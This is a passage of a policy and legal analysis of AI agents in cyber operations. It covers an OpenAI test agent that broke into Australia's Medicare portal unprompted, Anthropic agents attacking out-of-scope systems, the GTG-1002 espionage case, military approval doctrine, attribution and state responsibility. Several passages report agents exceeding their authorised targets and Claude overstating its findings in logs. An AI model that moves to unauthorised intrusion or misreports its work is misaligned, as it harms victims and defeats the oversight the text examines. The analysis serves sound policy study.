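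A worm that spreads too far is also a different case, because its author wrote it to enter computers without permission, and it does so in more places than the author wanted. At OpenAI, the researchers wanted to know what Australia spends on medicines, which is a lawful question. The agent could have answered from public sources or reported that it had failed, but it chose on its own to break in instead. People had set the goal, but nobody chose the portal as a target or approved moving from searching to intrusion. Nobody was able to stop the agent either, because OpenAI did not notice the intrusion for 54 days.

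Some of the other incidents may fit this description less well. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* reports that Anthropic's agents kept attacking an outside system for hours after their own logs showed that the target was outside the bounds of their prompt. A prompt that limits targets sounds like one for an authorised hacking exercise. If it was, people did order an intrusion and the agents hit the wrong victim, which makes the incident more like the worm.

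Human decisions mattered even in the Australian case. OpenAI chose to run a model without the usual safeguards and to let it use the live internet. Stone cites a New York Times report that employees had warned the company months before the Hugging Face breach that it was not monitoring tests properly, and that the company did not heed them. If so, it had reason to expect some kind of trouble, even though nobody wanted this intrusion. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments, and says its current monitoring would have caught the Australian activity and alerted staff. Whether it should be liable for what happened before these changes is a matter for domestic law.

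It is also hard for victims to prove whether anyone ordered an intrusion. Investigators can learn from a server what an agent did there, but the agent's instructions are in the developer's records. Stone points out that AI companies hold almost all the evidence that victims need. Australia therefore depends largely on OpenAI for the claim that nobody ordered the break-in. The claim is believable, since it is hard to see what OpenAI would gain by stealing aggregate health statistics from a government it was courting. The same claim would be much harder to accept from a hostile intelligence service whose agent had broken into a defence ministry.

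### Hostile acts without hostile decisions

Cory Alpert, a University of Melbourne researcher who previously served in the Biden White House, argues in the Lowy Institute article that governments could mistake an accident involving an AI agent for an attack. If the agent had belonged to a Russian or Chinese organisation, he writes, Australia would have assumed, rightly in his view, that an adversary had made a deliberate political choice. Governments have long treated intrusions as evidence of a decision, but Alpert argues that when an AI agent commits a hostile act, there may be no human decision behind it. Australia had weeks to investigate, but leaders in a crisis might have only minutes.

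The argument also applies to allies. The White House promotes American AI as "trusted technology", which assumes that a company's home country is a good guide to how its systems will behave. Alpert replies that an alliance is a fact about the people behind a technology and is little help in predicting what the technology will do.

Alpert's warning about misreading an accident is plausible, but the Medicare breach is weak evidence for it. Australia never had to interpret an unexplained intrusion, because it apparently noticed nothing until OpenAI sent an email naming the culprit and explaining what had happened. Alpert's other example, from September, is a false AI-generated intelligence report that nearly led US forces to intercept a Chinese ship. In that case AI misinformed the decision-makers, but no agent committed a hostile act, so the example shows the danger of relying on AI in a crisis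 more than the danger of unordered intrusions.

Even before AI agents, an intrusion did not reliably show that a foreign government had decided to target the victim. Criminals break into government networks for money, and a worm can spread to countries its makers never meant to reach. In the documented espionage operations of 2025 and 2026, people still chose at least the first targets in every case where the published accounts make clear who chose them. A government that finds an agent searching its foreign ministry's email for war plans therefore still has good reason to suspect that someone sent it. It has less reason when the agent takes something of little value to a spy, as happened with the Medicare portal.

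Alpert concludes by warning of a hostile act "committed with nobody having made the decision". No person decided that the agent should enter the portal, but somebody at OpenAI decided to run the test and how closely to watch it. A victim state that cannot find a hostile order can at least ask about those choices. Alpert does not discuss how the possibility of accident also gives an excuse to any state that did order an intrusion. After 2026, such a state can blame a malfunctioning agent and cite real precedents.

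## How military and national doctrine authorises AI agents in cyber operations

Doctrine is an armed force's official guidance on how it operates. Together with related orders and directives, it determines who may approve a cyber operation, what the targets may be and which checks come first. At least on paper, these arrangements are stricter than those for OpenAI's agent, which entered the Medicare portal without any official having to sign off. A military operation can comply with all of these documents and still break international law, but they largely determine whether a person will have made the decisions that are later examined under that law.

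The United States publishes more of this material than most cyber powers do, so outsiders can follow its approval process in some detail.

### From the president to the operator

In 2018 US Cyber Command, which directs the military's cyber operations, adopted an approach called persistent engagement. Its premise is that rivals are in constant contact in cyberspace, so a force that waits for a major attack will lose ground through many small ones. The Defense Department's cyber strategy of the same year added "defend forward", which means acting against malicious activity at its source, even when it falls below the level of armed conflict. Because the source is usually a foreign network, the military began to intrude on foreign networks routinely in peacetime.

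AI agents suit persistent engagement because constant contact with adversaries takes many skilled people, but the theory assumes that people choose the moves. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, who did most to develop it, expected rivals to settle on limits through tacit bargaining, with each side learning from the other's conduct what the other would tolerate. If an American AI agent breaks into a power company that nobody meant to target, the other side will draw a false conclusion about what the United States considers acceptable.

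Joint doctrine, which applies to all the US armed services, sets out procedures for carrying out the strategy. The 2018 edition of Joint Publication 3-12, *Cyberspace Operations*, distinguishes exploitation, which covers intelligence gathering and preparation for later operations, from attack, which denies an adversary the use of something or manipulates it. Before an attack, planners propose a target, analysts check the intelligence behind it, lawyers review the plan, and a commander approves it within the rules of engagement. A team then carries out the order.

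The procedure relies on the team to stay with the approved target and to notice when it is about to move from exploitation to attack. An agent with a broad goal and enough access could make that move with a single command. How much the agent decides also depends on how precisely the commander describes the target. The operators behind GTG-1002 approved whole organisations and left Claude to choose most of the machines. An American commander who approved "the ministry's network" would give an agent the same latitude. Listing individual machines would leave the agent less to decide, but would also lose much of the speed that makes agents attractive.

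A 2012 US directive, which Edward Snowden leaked, required presidential approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences, such as loss of life or serious damage to property. President Trump replaced it in 2018 with a classified memorandum, NSPM-13. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that the memorandum allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive operations. Also in 2018, Congress classed secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which exempts them from the presidential finding that covert action requires. The Pentagon must still notify Congress of sensitive operations within 48 hours.

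Offensive operations usually rest on Title 10 of the US Code for the military or Title 50 for the intelligence agencies, according to *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Under either title, authority passes from one person to another. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI in national security, defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals". An AI agent therefore cannot be a link in that chain, and its actions must fall within authority that a person holds. Operational orders, which remain mostly secret, determine how senior that person must be and how closely the order must describe what the agent may do.

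### Directive 3000.09 and its cyber exclusion

The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, does not cover cyber agents. The directive took effect on 25 January 2023, and clause 1.1.b(1) excludes "Autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" from its scope.

The first version of the directive, from 2012, contained a similar exclusion. It set no level of human control for cyber tools, so other rules could still set one. Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) therefore went a little too far in inferring that the Pentagon was permitting less human control over software that deploys malware.

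Still, cyber agents are exempt from several requirements that apply to autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, once before development and again before fielding. The weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must also complete an engagement within the time and place the commander intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator. A similar requirement to stop or get further input would be useful for a cyber agent whose route leads out of the approved network.

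Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot, even for the weapons it covers. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that "human judgment" refers to decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which can then operate autonomously. A defence official quoted by the news site NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave a different impression, saying the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The Congressional Research Service's reading fits the directive's text better. Under either reading, assurances based on the directive do not extend to cyber agents.

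On 5 June 2026, NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of War (the Secretary of Defense's title since 2025) 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending on 24 July. NSPM-11 contains no instruction to bring cyber capabilities within the directive, so their exclusion still holds unless the Pentagon chose to drop it.

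### Testing, and who can switch an agent off

The Department of War's more recent *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), or Instruction 3600.03, does cover AI in cyber weapons. It took effect on 15 July 2026 and requires the armed services to test cyber weapons before using them. These weapons include any code whose decision logic causes an attack effect, and the instruction expressly includes AI-enabled logic. Testers consider, among other things, collateral damage, command and control, reliability, misuse and how easily someone could trace the tool to its source.

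They must also record the conditions in which a tool would fail, and keep evaluating it once it is in use. This is harder with an agent than with ordinary malware. Testers can run malware repeatedly against a copy of the target network and expect much the same behaviour each time. An agent may take a different route on every run, and the real network will contain things that the copy did not.

The instruction excludes unmodified, publicly available software, so a commercial coding agent used as sold might need no test. A framework like the one GTG-1002's operators built around Claude Code would probably count as new code with decision logic. The instruction also excludes the National Security Agency's signals intelligence tools. In an emergency, combatant commanders, who head the military's regional and functional commands, can waive some but not all of the test criteria. The template for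 requesting such a waiver from Cyber Command lets them request one of unlimited duration.

Passing the tests also doesn't show that a commander has given the agent a sensible order. If the order is vague, even a reliable agent can end up choosing whom to attack.

NSPM-11 adds a general requirement that AI systems used in national security be steerable and controllable. Controllability includes the ability to monitor and correct a system. The memorandum also has a narrow accountability clause, under which commanders and agency heads remain accountable for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans. The clause does not mention foreigners whose computers an agent might enter.

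The White House also wants contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which US forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's approval. The order came after a dispute with Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The military has reason to want this, since a supplier could otherwise cut off access halfway through a mission. But that power is also an outside check on an agent that goes wrong. If suppliers lose it over military systems, the government's own monitoring has to be good enough to replace it.

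### The March strategy and the August memorandum

The clearest public commitment to AI agents in US cyber policy is in President Trump's *Cyber Strategy for America*, which the White House released on 6 March 2026. The strategy pledges to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" to scale up network defence and disruption. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* interprets this as a sign that agents have become instruments of both defence and offence. The pledge itself does not specify who could approve such an agent or set any limit on its targets.

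The strategy also promised to "unleash the private sector" against adversary networks (quoted in *White House Establishes Program*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss). The White House acted on that promise on 12 August with *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which creates a programme that allows American companies to secretly enter the computers of foreign criminal groups to collect information, or to disrupt and destroy what they find there.

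To take part, a company must pass vetting and sign a contract with the Department of Justice or the Department of Homeland Security. The departments can require it to deposit at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks the contract. The company gathers information about threats from private clients and public agencies, then proposes an operation to the National Coordination Center, a federal body. Two executive directors, one from each department, must review each proposal and give written approval and direction before the company acts. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law.

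The target must be a foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against the US government, Americans or US interests. It must not be a state body or "wholly operated" at a foreign government's direction. Officials will assume that a group meets this second condition unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. The memorandum's text allows operations against some state-associated groups, although CSIS reads it as forbidding them. For example, a company could target a ransomware gang that works partly for Russian intelligence and partly for itself, because the state does not wholly operate it. The Russian government might still regard the gang's members as its own people.

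CSIS also doubts that the programme's legal basis is clear. Neither department holds Title 10 authority. Parts of both have Title 50 authority, but some of the activities look more like law enforcement. Working out whether a gang serves a state can take months, by which time the company may have missed its chance to act.

The memorandum does not mention AI agents. Its only reference to automation is that the National Coordination Center should, where appropriate, automate parts of the government's side of the programme. The government is bringing companies in for their scale and speed, so they will very probably want to use agents, and the published text does not forbid it. A classified annex covers the workflow and how officials check targets, and may contain more on this.

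How far the requirement of written approval guarantees human direction depends on what the approval describes. Suppose the directors allow a company to wipe a fraud group's server, and the company's agent discovers that the group keeps a copy of its data on a hijacked hospital server in Brazil. If the approval covers only the first server, the agent has no authority to touch the second. A company that discovers it has gone beyond an approval must stop and notify the center immediately, but the agent may have deleted the copy before any employee notices. If the approval covers "the group's infrastructure", the company could argue that this includes the hospital's server, even though the directors had never heard of it.

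The White House's examples of overreach all involve Americans or computers in the United States, though the duty to stop is not limited to those cases. The departments had until 11 October to write detailed procedures, which could settle how specific an approval must be. The memorandum stresses federal control partly to keep the companies within the US law against computer hacking, but the same language may help a foreign government argue that the companies' acts are those of the United States.

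### Army Cyber Command's agents

Army Cyber Command provides some of the best public evidence of how a military is using agents. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, which trains agents for jobs that people normally do, such as network analyst. The agents practise in an isolated environment before they work in the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that by October the task force had planned an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. Such teams defend networks, which is very different from sending an agent into a foreign ministry's network.

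Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said none of its agents had strayed yet. Eubank compared them to inexperienced human operators, who are allowed to do only a little at first, and described basing guardrails on what people had learned about securing, defending and attacking networks. The command then asks how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

Eubank told the same conference that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop" (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). A governance board within the command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. "Human in the loop" normally means that a person must approve an action before the system takes it. But Ceder also reports that each team of agents checked in with its human team daily, which alone would be closer to review after the fact. Eubank said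 an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Nobody can examine work in detail at that pace, so the supervisors must be relying on samples or summaries, or slowing the agents down.

ECHOTRIBBLE, an offensive programme at the same command, would go much further. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that the command circulated to potential contractors and The Intercept obtained. The command wants a platform for agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and capable of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". In answers to contractors' questions, it said the programme was "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Neutralising a threat could mean disabling it, temporarily or completely, or deleting it from the target.

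The documents are evidence of what the Army wants to buy. They do not show that it has attacked anyone with an agent, and they are compatible with Eubank's statement, which was about work "right now". They also do not make clear whether a person or the agent would decide what counts as a target, which is the most important question. An agent that identifies "identified" targets might be looking for machines on a list that a commander has approved, which would fit the approval process in joint doctrine fairly well. It might also be deciding for itself what counts as a threat, a decision that the process reserves for people.

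David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal and founder of an organisation that advocates a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous". He pointed out that AI systems had knowingly attacked systems that were not their intended targets. The intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents support the concern, although they happened in training and testing. Eubank's board might catch an agent prone to such attacks before it reached an enemy network. It is unclear whether the board would have a say over ECHOTRIBBLE.

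### Britain, France, Canada and NATO

American allies have published less about AI agents, partly because their main texts on offensive cyber operations are older. Britain's National Cyber Force, which combines military and intelligence personnel, set out its principles in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023). It commits to being accountable, which includes ministerial approval, judicial oversight and parliamentary scrutiny. It also commits to being precise in the timing and targeting of its operations, and calibrated, which means carefully assessing their likely impact.

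These principles restrict AI agents even though they don't mention them. An officer will struggle to describe an operation as precise if they can't tell a minister which systems the agent will enter. But the principles don't require a human to carry out the operation directly, and an agent that made fewer mistakes than a tired human operator might satisfy them better.

France's armed forces ministry published the public elements of its doctrine on offensive cyber operations in 2019. These operations come under the president's authority and the orders of the chief of the defence staff, and a cyber commander plans and coordinates them. The doctrine requires commanders to control the risks that effects will spread beyond the target and that others will steal or reuse French tools. It predates AI agents and does not deal with them, but an agent left to work in a foreign network adds to both risks.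 The agent could move beyond its target, and an adversary who captured it might learn its instructions as well as its code.

Canada sets its rules in a statute, the Communications Security Establishment Act of 2019. The defence minister can authorise the country's signals intelligence agency to carry out offensive operations, which the act calls active cyber operations, if the foreign minister requests them or consents. An authorisation can cover whole classes of activities and last up to a year. The minister need not approve each target, which leaves room for AI agents. The act forbids the agency to cause death or bodily harm intentionally or through criminal negligence, or to direct an operation at infrastructure in Canada. If an AI agent enters a server in Montreal without being instructed to, it is debatable whether the agency has "directed" an operation at that server. The ban on causing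 harm through criminal negligence is easier to apply, because a court could examine how carefully officials prepared and supervised the agent.

NATO relies on its members for offensive cyber operations. A NATO commander asks for an effect, such as the loss of an enemy's communications at a certain hour, and an ally volunteers to provide it while keeping control of its own tools. The ally may disclose little about its methods, so the commander could receive the effect without knowing that an AI agent had produced it. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, include accountability and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. They apply to AI in general and leave the detailed approval of an agent to the country that runs it.

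### China and Russia

China and Russia publish much less about who approves a cyber operation. China's 2019 defence white paper describes war as moving towards "intelligent warfare", and Chinese military writing since then has given AI a growing role in command and in operations across networks. Editions of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's military academies, treat reconnaissance of an opponent's network as preparation for attacking it. This makes moving from reconnaissance to attack seem a rather small step, whereas American doctrine expects a new decision at that point. But the textbook is not binding, and outsiders cannot tell how closely commanders follow it.

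China is more cautious at the UN. Its 2021 position paper on military AI calls for weapon systems to remain under human control, but does not explain what that would require of an agent in a computer network.

GTG-1002 is the nearest thing to evidence of Chinese practice, if Anthropic is right that the state sponsored it. The three approvals its operators gave resemble the phased approval an American commander might want, but it is unclear whether any rule required them.

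Russia's defence ministry published its *Conceptual Views* on the armed forces' activities in the information space in 2011. The document treats both technical operations and psychological influence as information war, and emphasises restraint, conflict prevention and the right of self-defence. It does not set out an approval process for offensive operations, and it long predates AI agents. In GTG-20006, an operation that Anthropic connects to Russian state espionage, humans made targeting decisions while some jobs ran unattended. A government arguing that a Russian officer must have approved a particular step would have no published Russian rule to cite, and would have to establish that approval from evidence of the operation itself.

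## Finding out who was behind an agent's operation

A government that wants to accuse a foreign officer of approving an intrusion first has to find out who carried it out. This is factual attribution, which means establishing from evidence which machines, people and organisation carried out an operation. The word "attribution" also has two other meanings. Political attribution is a government's decision to publicly name whoever it considers to be behind an operation. Legal attribution is the finding that the conduct counts in law as the conduct of a state.

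A government may be certain of the facts but keep quiet to protect a source or a trade deal, or it may accuse a rival on thin evidence. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) explains that a public accusation cannot by itself justify countermeasures, because countermeasures require a wrongful act that the law attributes to a state. That legal finding depends on the facts, and AI agents change how investigators establish them.

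### How investigators usually work

Investigators compare a new intrusion with older ones. They look at the servers and internet domains the intruders used, because groups sometimes reuse them, and check the malware for code they have seen before. Intruders also have habits, such as typing commands in a certain order or repeating a misspelling, and many work regular office hours. Notes in the code may be in a language that helps identify them.

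Unit 42 used several of these clues to investigate a group it calls CL-UNK-1068. It concluded with high confidence that the group was Chinese, based on the origin of its tools, language traces in configuration files and a long record of targeting critical infrastructure in Asia. It was less sure that the group's purpose was espionage and could not fully rule out crime. VPNCentral's *China-linked hackers quietly targeted Southeast Asian military systems for years, researchers say* reports that, for that campaign, Unit 42 also used working hours that fitted the UTC+8 time zone. Unit 42's confidence in that case was only moderate. China shares the time zone with Taiwan, Singapore and Perth.

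Such clues can point to a country but rarely to a ministry or a military unit. Identifying the ministry or unit usually takes intelligence, such as an intercepted call, an informant or access to the attackers' own network. Dutch media reported in 2018 that the Dutch intelligence service had broken into the network of the Russian group Cozy Bear and watched its members through a security camera.

When governments name a culprit, they often do it together. In August 2025, agencies from several countries, including Spain's intelligence service, published an advisory in which they blamed Chinese state-sponsored actors for the Salt Typhoon hacking campaign and named three entities. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025) that China opposed both hacking and "spreading disinformation out of political agenda".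 A joint statement carries more weight than one government's accusation, although the signatories may all depend on one ally's source.

China also names suspects. In June 2025, police in Guangzhou issued warrants for 20 people they identified as members of Taiwan's military cyber command and offered a reward of 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) for each (Taipei Times, 2025). Taiwan denied the allegation.

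### How sure a state has to be

International law sets no single standard of proof. Chen and colleagues describe four standards that courts use, from "beyond reasonable doubt" down to *prima facie* evidence, which is enough only if nobody rebuts it. The International Court of Justice has required "fully conclusive" evidence for exceptionally grave charges. But cyber accusations seldom reach a court, and the prevailing view among scholars is that the more severe the response a state plans, the stronger its evidence should be.

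States describe their standards for attribution loosely. The Czech Republic wants "a sufficient degree of certainty" and Germany "a sufficient level of confidence". Estonia asks for reasonable rather than absolute certainty, while Brazil warns that the difficulty of attribution does not justify lowering the standard.

The Chinese and European lawyers who wrote the report with Chen disagree about the standard of proof for attributing an operation outside court. The Europeans hold that international law sets no particular standard, so a state acts at its own risk and may itself commit a wrong if it blames the wrong party. The Chinese team says a state must meet some threshold before it takes countermeasures, though it is unsure whether anyone can define that threshold. The disagreement matters most when a state identifies the right party on poor evidence, because the Chinese team's threshold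 could still rule out countermeasures.

None of the national positions examined treats publishing the evidence as a legal duty, though Russia thinks states should not make public accusations without technical evidence. The UN experts' report of 2015 recommended that states substantiate their accusations, and noted that signs of an operation coming from a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. Under one of the eleven UN cyber norms, states should also consider all relevant information after an incident, including its wider context, the difficulty of attribution, and the nature and extent of the consequences. The norm lists useful things to check but doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

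### From the model to the state

Suppose an agent has broken into a foreign ministry. To blame a state, an investigator has to work out which model ran the agent, which account or downloaded copy of the model it used, who operated it, which organisation that person worked for, and whether a state was behind the organisation.

The ministry may well be able to tell from the speed of the commands that software issued them. Its records will seldom show which model was used, and knowing the model would not identify who was behind the operation. The operators of GTG-1002, for example, used an American model, though Anthropic believes they are Chinese.

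Groups that use the same tools are also harder to tell apart. *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), from the security company Tenable, compares the Taiwan operation with a lone hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai and an extortion operation called JADEPUFFER. Tenable found no organisational connection between them, but their capabilities looked strikingly alike because freely available agent software gives its users similar methods. An analyst who classified intrusions by method might wrongly attribute all three to one group.

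A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so its user normally has an account with the provider. The provider may hold registration and payment details, network addresses, and a timestamped record of every prompt and answer. Ordinary hacking tools rarely leave such a full record with an outside company.

Operators can give false names and hide behind intermediaries. The Zhuhai hacker connected to two American coding agents through a third-party proxy service. The hacker also used a setting that limited the storage of responses on their own system, but according to Unit 42, this did not affect OpenAI's safety records. OpenAI had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings.

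An operator who uses a model with open weights is harder to trace. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run a private copy without a provider seeing the prompts. A list of everyone who downloaded a popular model would consist almost entirely of innocent people. Investigators instead have to find out who rented the server, who connected to it and what the operator left there.

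Some operators use open-weight models through a hosted service, in which case the provider's location matters. The Zhuhai hacker mainly used DeepSeek through the Chinese company's own service. Logs of the attacks may therefore exist in China, where an American investigator would struggle to get them.

Identifying the operator is the part of attribution where agents remove the most evidence. They can work through the night and write in almost any language, and the mistakes they make are not the operator's. But the operator still has to sleep, so the times of human approvals may show when that person works. Anthropic could have plotted those times in GTG-1002 to look for the operator's working hours, but it has not said whether it did. The victims would have seen pauses at most.

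Prompts can make up for much of the loss, because people have to tell a model what they want. The Zhuhai hacker's agent accidentally started a file server in the hacker's home directory, which exposed session logs, target lists and access keys. Unit 42 says this produced "forensic artifacts that would not have existed under manual execution". Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that its researchers could read the hacker's instructions to the models. They still did some traditional detective work, using the hacker's activity on the code-sharing site GitHub to support their assessment.

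Leaked conversations with an agent also helped Trend Micro, a security company, reconstruct intrusions into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. Technical indicators in another published report confirmed that it and Trend Micro were describing the same group.

Investigators can't assume an agent's log is accurate, though, because Claude often overstated its findings in GTG-1002. A log entry recording a theft is evidence only that the agent reported one, so investigators have to check it against the victim's records.

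When a large campaign hit many targets at once, analysts used to have some reason to infer that a large, well-funded team was behind it. That inference is now much weaker because one operator can deploy hundreds or thousands of agents, as *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) points out. The paper gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million agent accounts.

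A prompt may mention a client or a deadline, but operators don't have to tell a model who employs them. Even in the case of GTG-10007, where Anthropic could describe two of the operators as undergraduates, it did not say that a government ran the group.

Agents make the least difference to tracing an operation from a contractor to the state behind it. A ministry still gives the contractor orders by phone, by email or in person, whatever tools the contractor then uses, and intelligence services still have to find those orders. However, they may have fewer people to intercept or recruit if agents let three operators do the work of thirty.

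### GTG-1002 and China's reply

GTG-1002 used a hosted model, so Anthropic had prompts, account data and a record of Claude's activity. Some of the evidence Anthropic published shows how the work was divided between Claude and the operators, but not who employed the operators. For instance, Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, so Anthropic concluded that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person.

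Investigators commonly identify a group by comparing its malware and habits with those seen in older operations. This group relied on open-source tools, so it left little custom malware to compare. It was also previously unknown, according to CyberScoop, so outsiders had no public record of its habits.

Anthropic nevertheless said "with high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star, noted that Anthropic's report did not explain how it had identified the hackers. A security consultant quoted in The Stack complained of the same omission, and analysts cited in The Express Tribune objected that the report lacked the technical indicators needed for independent verification. Anthropic did notify authorities and industry partners, who may have seen more than the public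 did.

Anthropic's investigators also used Claude extensively to analyse the data. That was sensible given the volume, but outsiders can't tell how far the attribution depends on Claude's analysis. Chen and colleagues accept the use of AI tools in attribution and see no reason to change the standard of proof for them, but they want closer scrutiny of whether people can explain and verify the results.

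China responded the day after the disclosure. In its Foreign Ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, Lin says he is not familiar with the specifics, calls such accusations groundless and without evidence, and rejects "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". Judging by the published report alone, the complaint about evidence was fair. But China had also dismissed the Salt Typhoon advisory, which several governments backed, so its denial is little help in judging whether Anthropic was right.

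No government appears to have endorsed the finding publicly. The US House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) described the link to China as Anthropic's assessment when it asked the company to testify. Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) likewise cited Anthropic when they wrote to the National Cyber Director. Graham (2025), the company's witness, called the campaign "CCP-sponsored" (meaning the Chinese Communist Party) in a disclosure form for the House hearing, but this is also Anthropic's own claim. MITRE more cautiously describes the group as a "likely China nexus espionage actor", which leaves open whether the state was involved.

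US agencies have accused Chinese organisations over AI in other cases. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in an advisory about copying the capabilities of American models. The agencies said the copying was "likely with Chinese government awareness", as La Nación (2026) reported. Their silence on GTG-1002 could reflect doubt, secrecy or diplomacy. Anthropic's finding is credible because the company had evidence that nobody else had, but another state would be unwise to retaliate based on what the company has published.

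### Taiwan: more evidence, no name

Dream published more of its reasoning about the Taiwan operation than Anthropic did about GTG-1002, but it didn't name a group. The operators' internal messages were in Simplified Chinese, the standard script in mainland China. The stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, which Paganini notes is the script used in government systems in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau.

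Tenable weighed three explanations: a state operation, a contractor or patriotic hacker close to the state, and a false flag, an operation disguised as another party's work. It considered the contractor or patriotic hacker most likely and a state operation nearly as likely. It also warned that all the evidence came from Dream and that no other company had confirmed a link to a Chinese state body.

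Agents weaken both main clues, the language in the files and the choice of targets. A model usually replies in the language of its instructions, so Simplified Chinese in an agent's files may show only which language somebody chose for the prompts. Tenable also notes that the targets match China's known intelligence priorities. But if the agents picked the later targets, which is disputed, those targets are weaker evidence of what the operators' employer wanted.

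The Taiwanese government has also been cautious. Its digital ministry referred to an "overseas source" without mentioning China, according to a Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor (2026). Taiwanese authorities do blame China in other contexts. Paganini cites the National Security Bureau's count of 2.6 million Chinese cyberattacks a day in 2025. In January, researchers quoted by The Washington Times (2026) named four groups behind attacks on Taiwan's critical infrastructure and noted that the hacking in 2025 had partly coincided with Chinese military patrols, a pattern that nobody could establish from one four-day operation.

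### Whether agents make attribution impossible

These cases give some support to the fear that agents will make attribution impossible. For that conclusion to follow, four things would have to be true:

- Agents remove the human traces that investigators rely on.
- Nothing replaces those traces.
- Attackers can convincingly forge whatever evidence is left.
- Tracing an agent to its owner does not show that anybody ordered the intrusion.

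Agents remove only some human traces. People still rented the servers and wrote the prompts, and even in Taiwan they did some of the work by hand. Csernatoni and Pawlak think agents make attribution harder but accept that existing methods can still work.

When attackers use a hosted model, the provider may have the whole conversation, which could replace the lost traces. There may be little to replace them if the attackers run a private copy of an open-weight model. Researchers found the Taiwan archive and the Zhuhai hacker's files because the operators had failed to protect them. A careful intelligence service might leave nothing exposed, and its victim would then depend on other intelligence.

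Attackers planted false clues about their identity before AI agents existed. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces copied from North Korean tools. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky spotted the forgery, and in 2020 the United States and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for the attack. An agent makes such forgery easier, since an operator can tell it to write comments in Russian, work Moscow hours and use a Russian group's favourite tools. An agent may also create false clues by accident, and Csernatoni and Pawlak include hallucinations among the risks.

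But a forger has to make false clues consistent with evidence they can't see, such as payment records or an intercepted call. The instruction to plant those clues may also survive in a log. A false flag is therefore most dangerous when the victim has only technical clues and little time.

The hardest possibility to deal with is that nobody ordered the intrusion. Suppose Services Australia had noticed the break-in at its Medicare portal and traced it to OpenAI. That factual attribution would have been correct, but treating the intrusion as American espionage would have been a mistake. The 2015 UN report's warning about an operation's territorial origin applies here, as does the norm on considering all relevant information. Before accusing the United States, Australia would have needed to ask what the agent's instructions were, whether anyone had used the data and whether OpenAI had known.

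Even then, investigators could find out whose agent it was, but it would be harder to find out whether anybody intended the intrusion, because the agent's owner holds the logs. An intelligence service probably won't hand them over, and Chen and colleagues find no rule in current law that would make the accused state prove its innocence.

In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice allowed a victim state to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence because another state had exclusive control of the territory where the events took place. The victim of an agent's operation could argue that exclusive control of the agent's logs should have the same effect, though no international court appears to have decided the point.

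## When an agent's conduct counts as the conduct of a state

If logs show that a particular captain or company was running the agent that broke into a foreign ministry, factual attribution is complete, but this doesn't establish that the intrusion was the conduct of a state. That depends on the rules of legal attribution, nearly all of which concern a state's relationship with people, such as whether it employs them, gave them their powers or sent them. Whether the intrusion also breached an international obligation is a separate question.

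### The rules of attribution

The International Law Commission (2001) set out the rules in the Articles on State Responsibility. The five that matter most for AI agents appear below, with their counterparts in *Tallinn Manual 2.0*.

| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | Condition | Tallinn Manual 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any state organ, whatever its function or rank, including every person or entity with that status under domestic law | The organ acts in an official capacity | Rule 15 |
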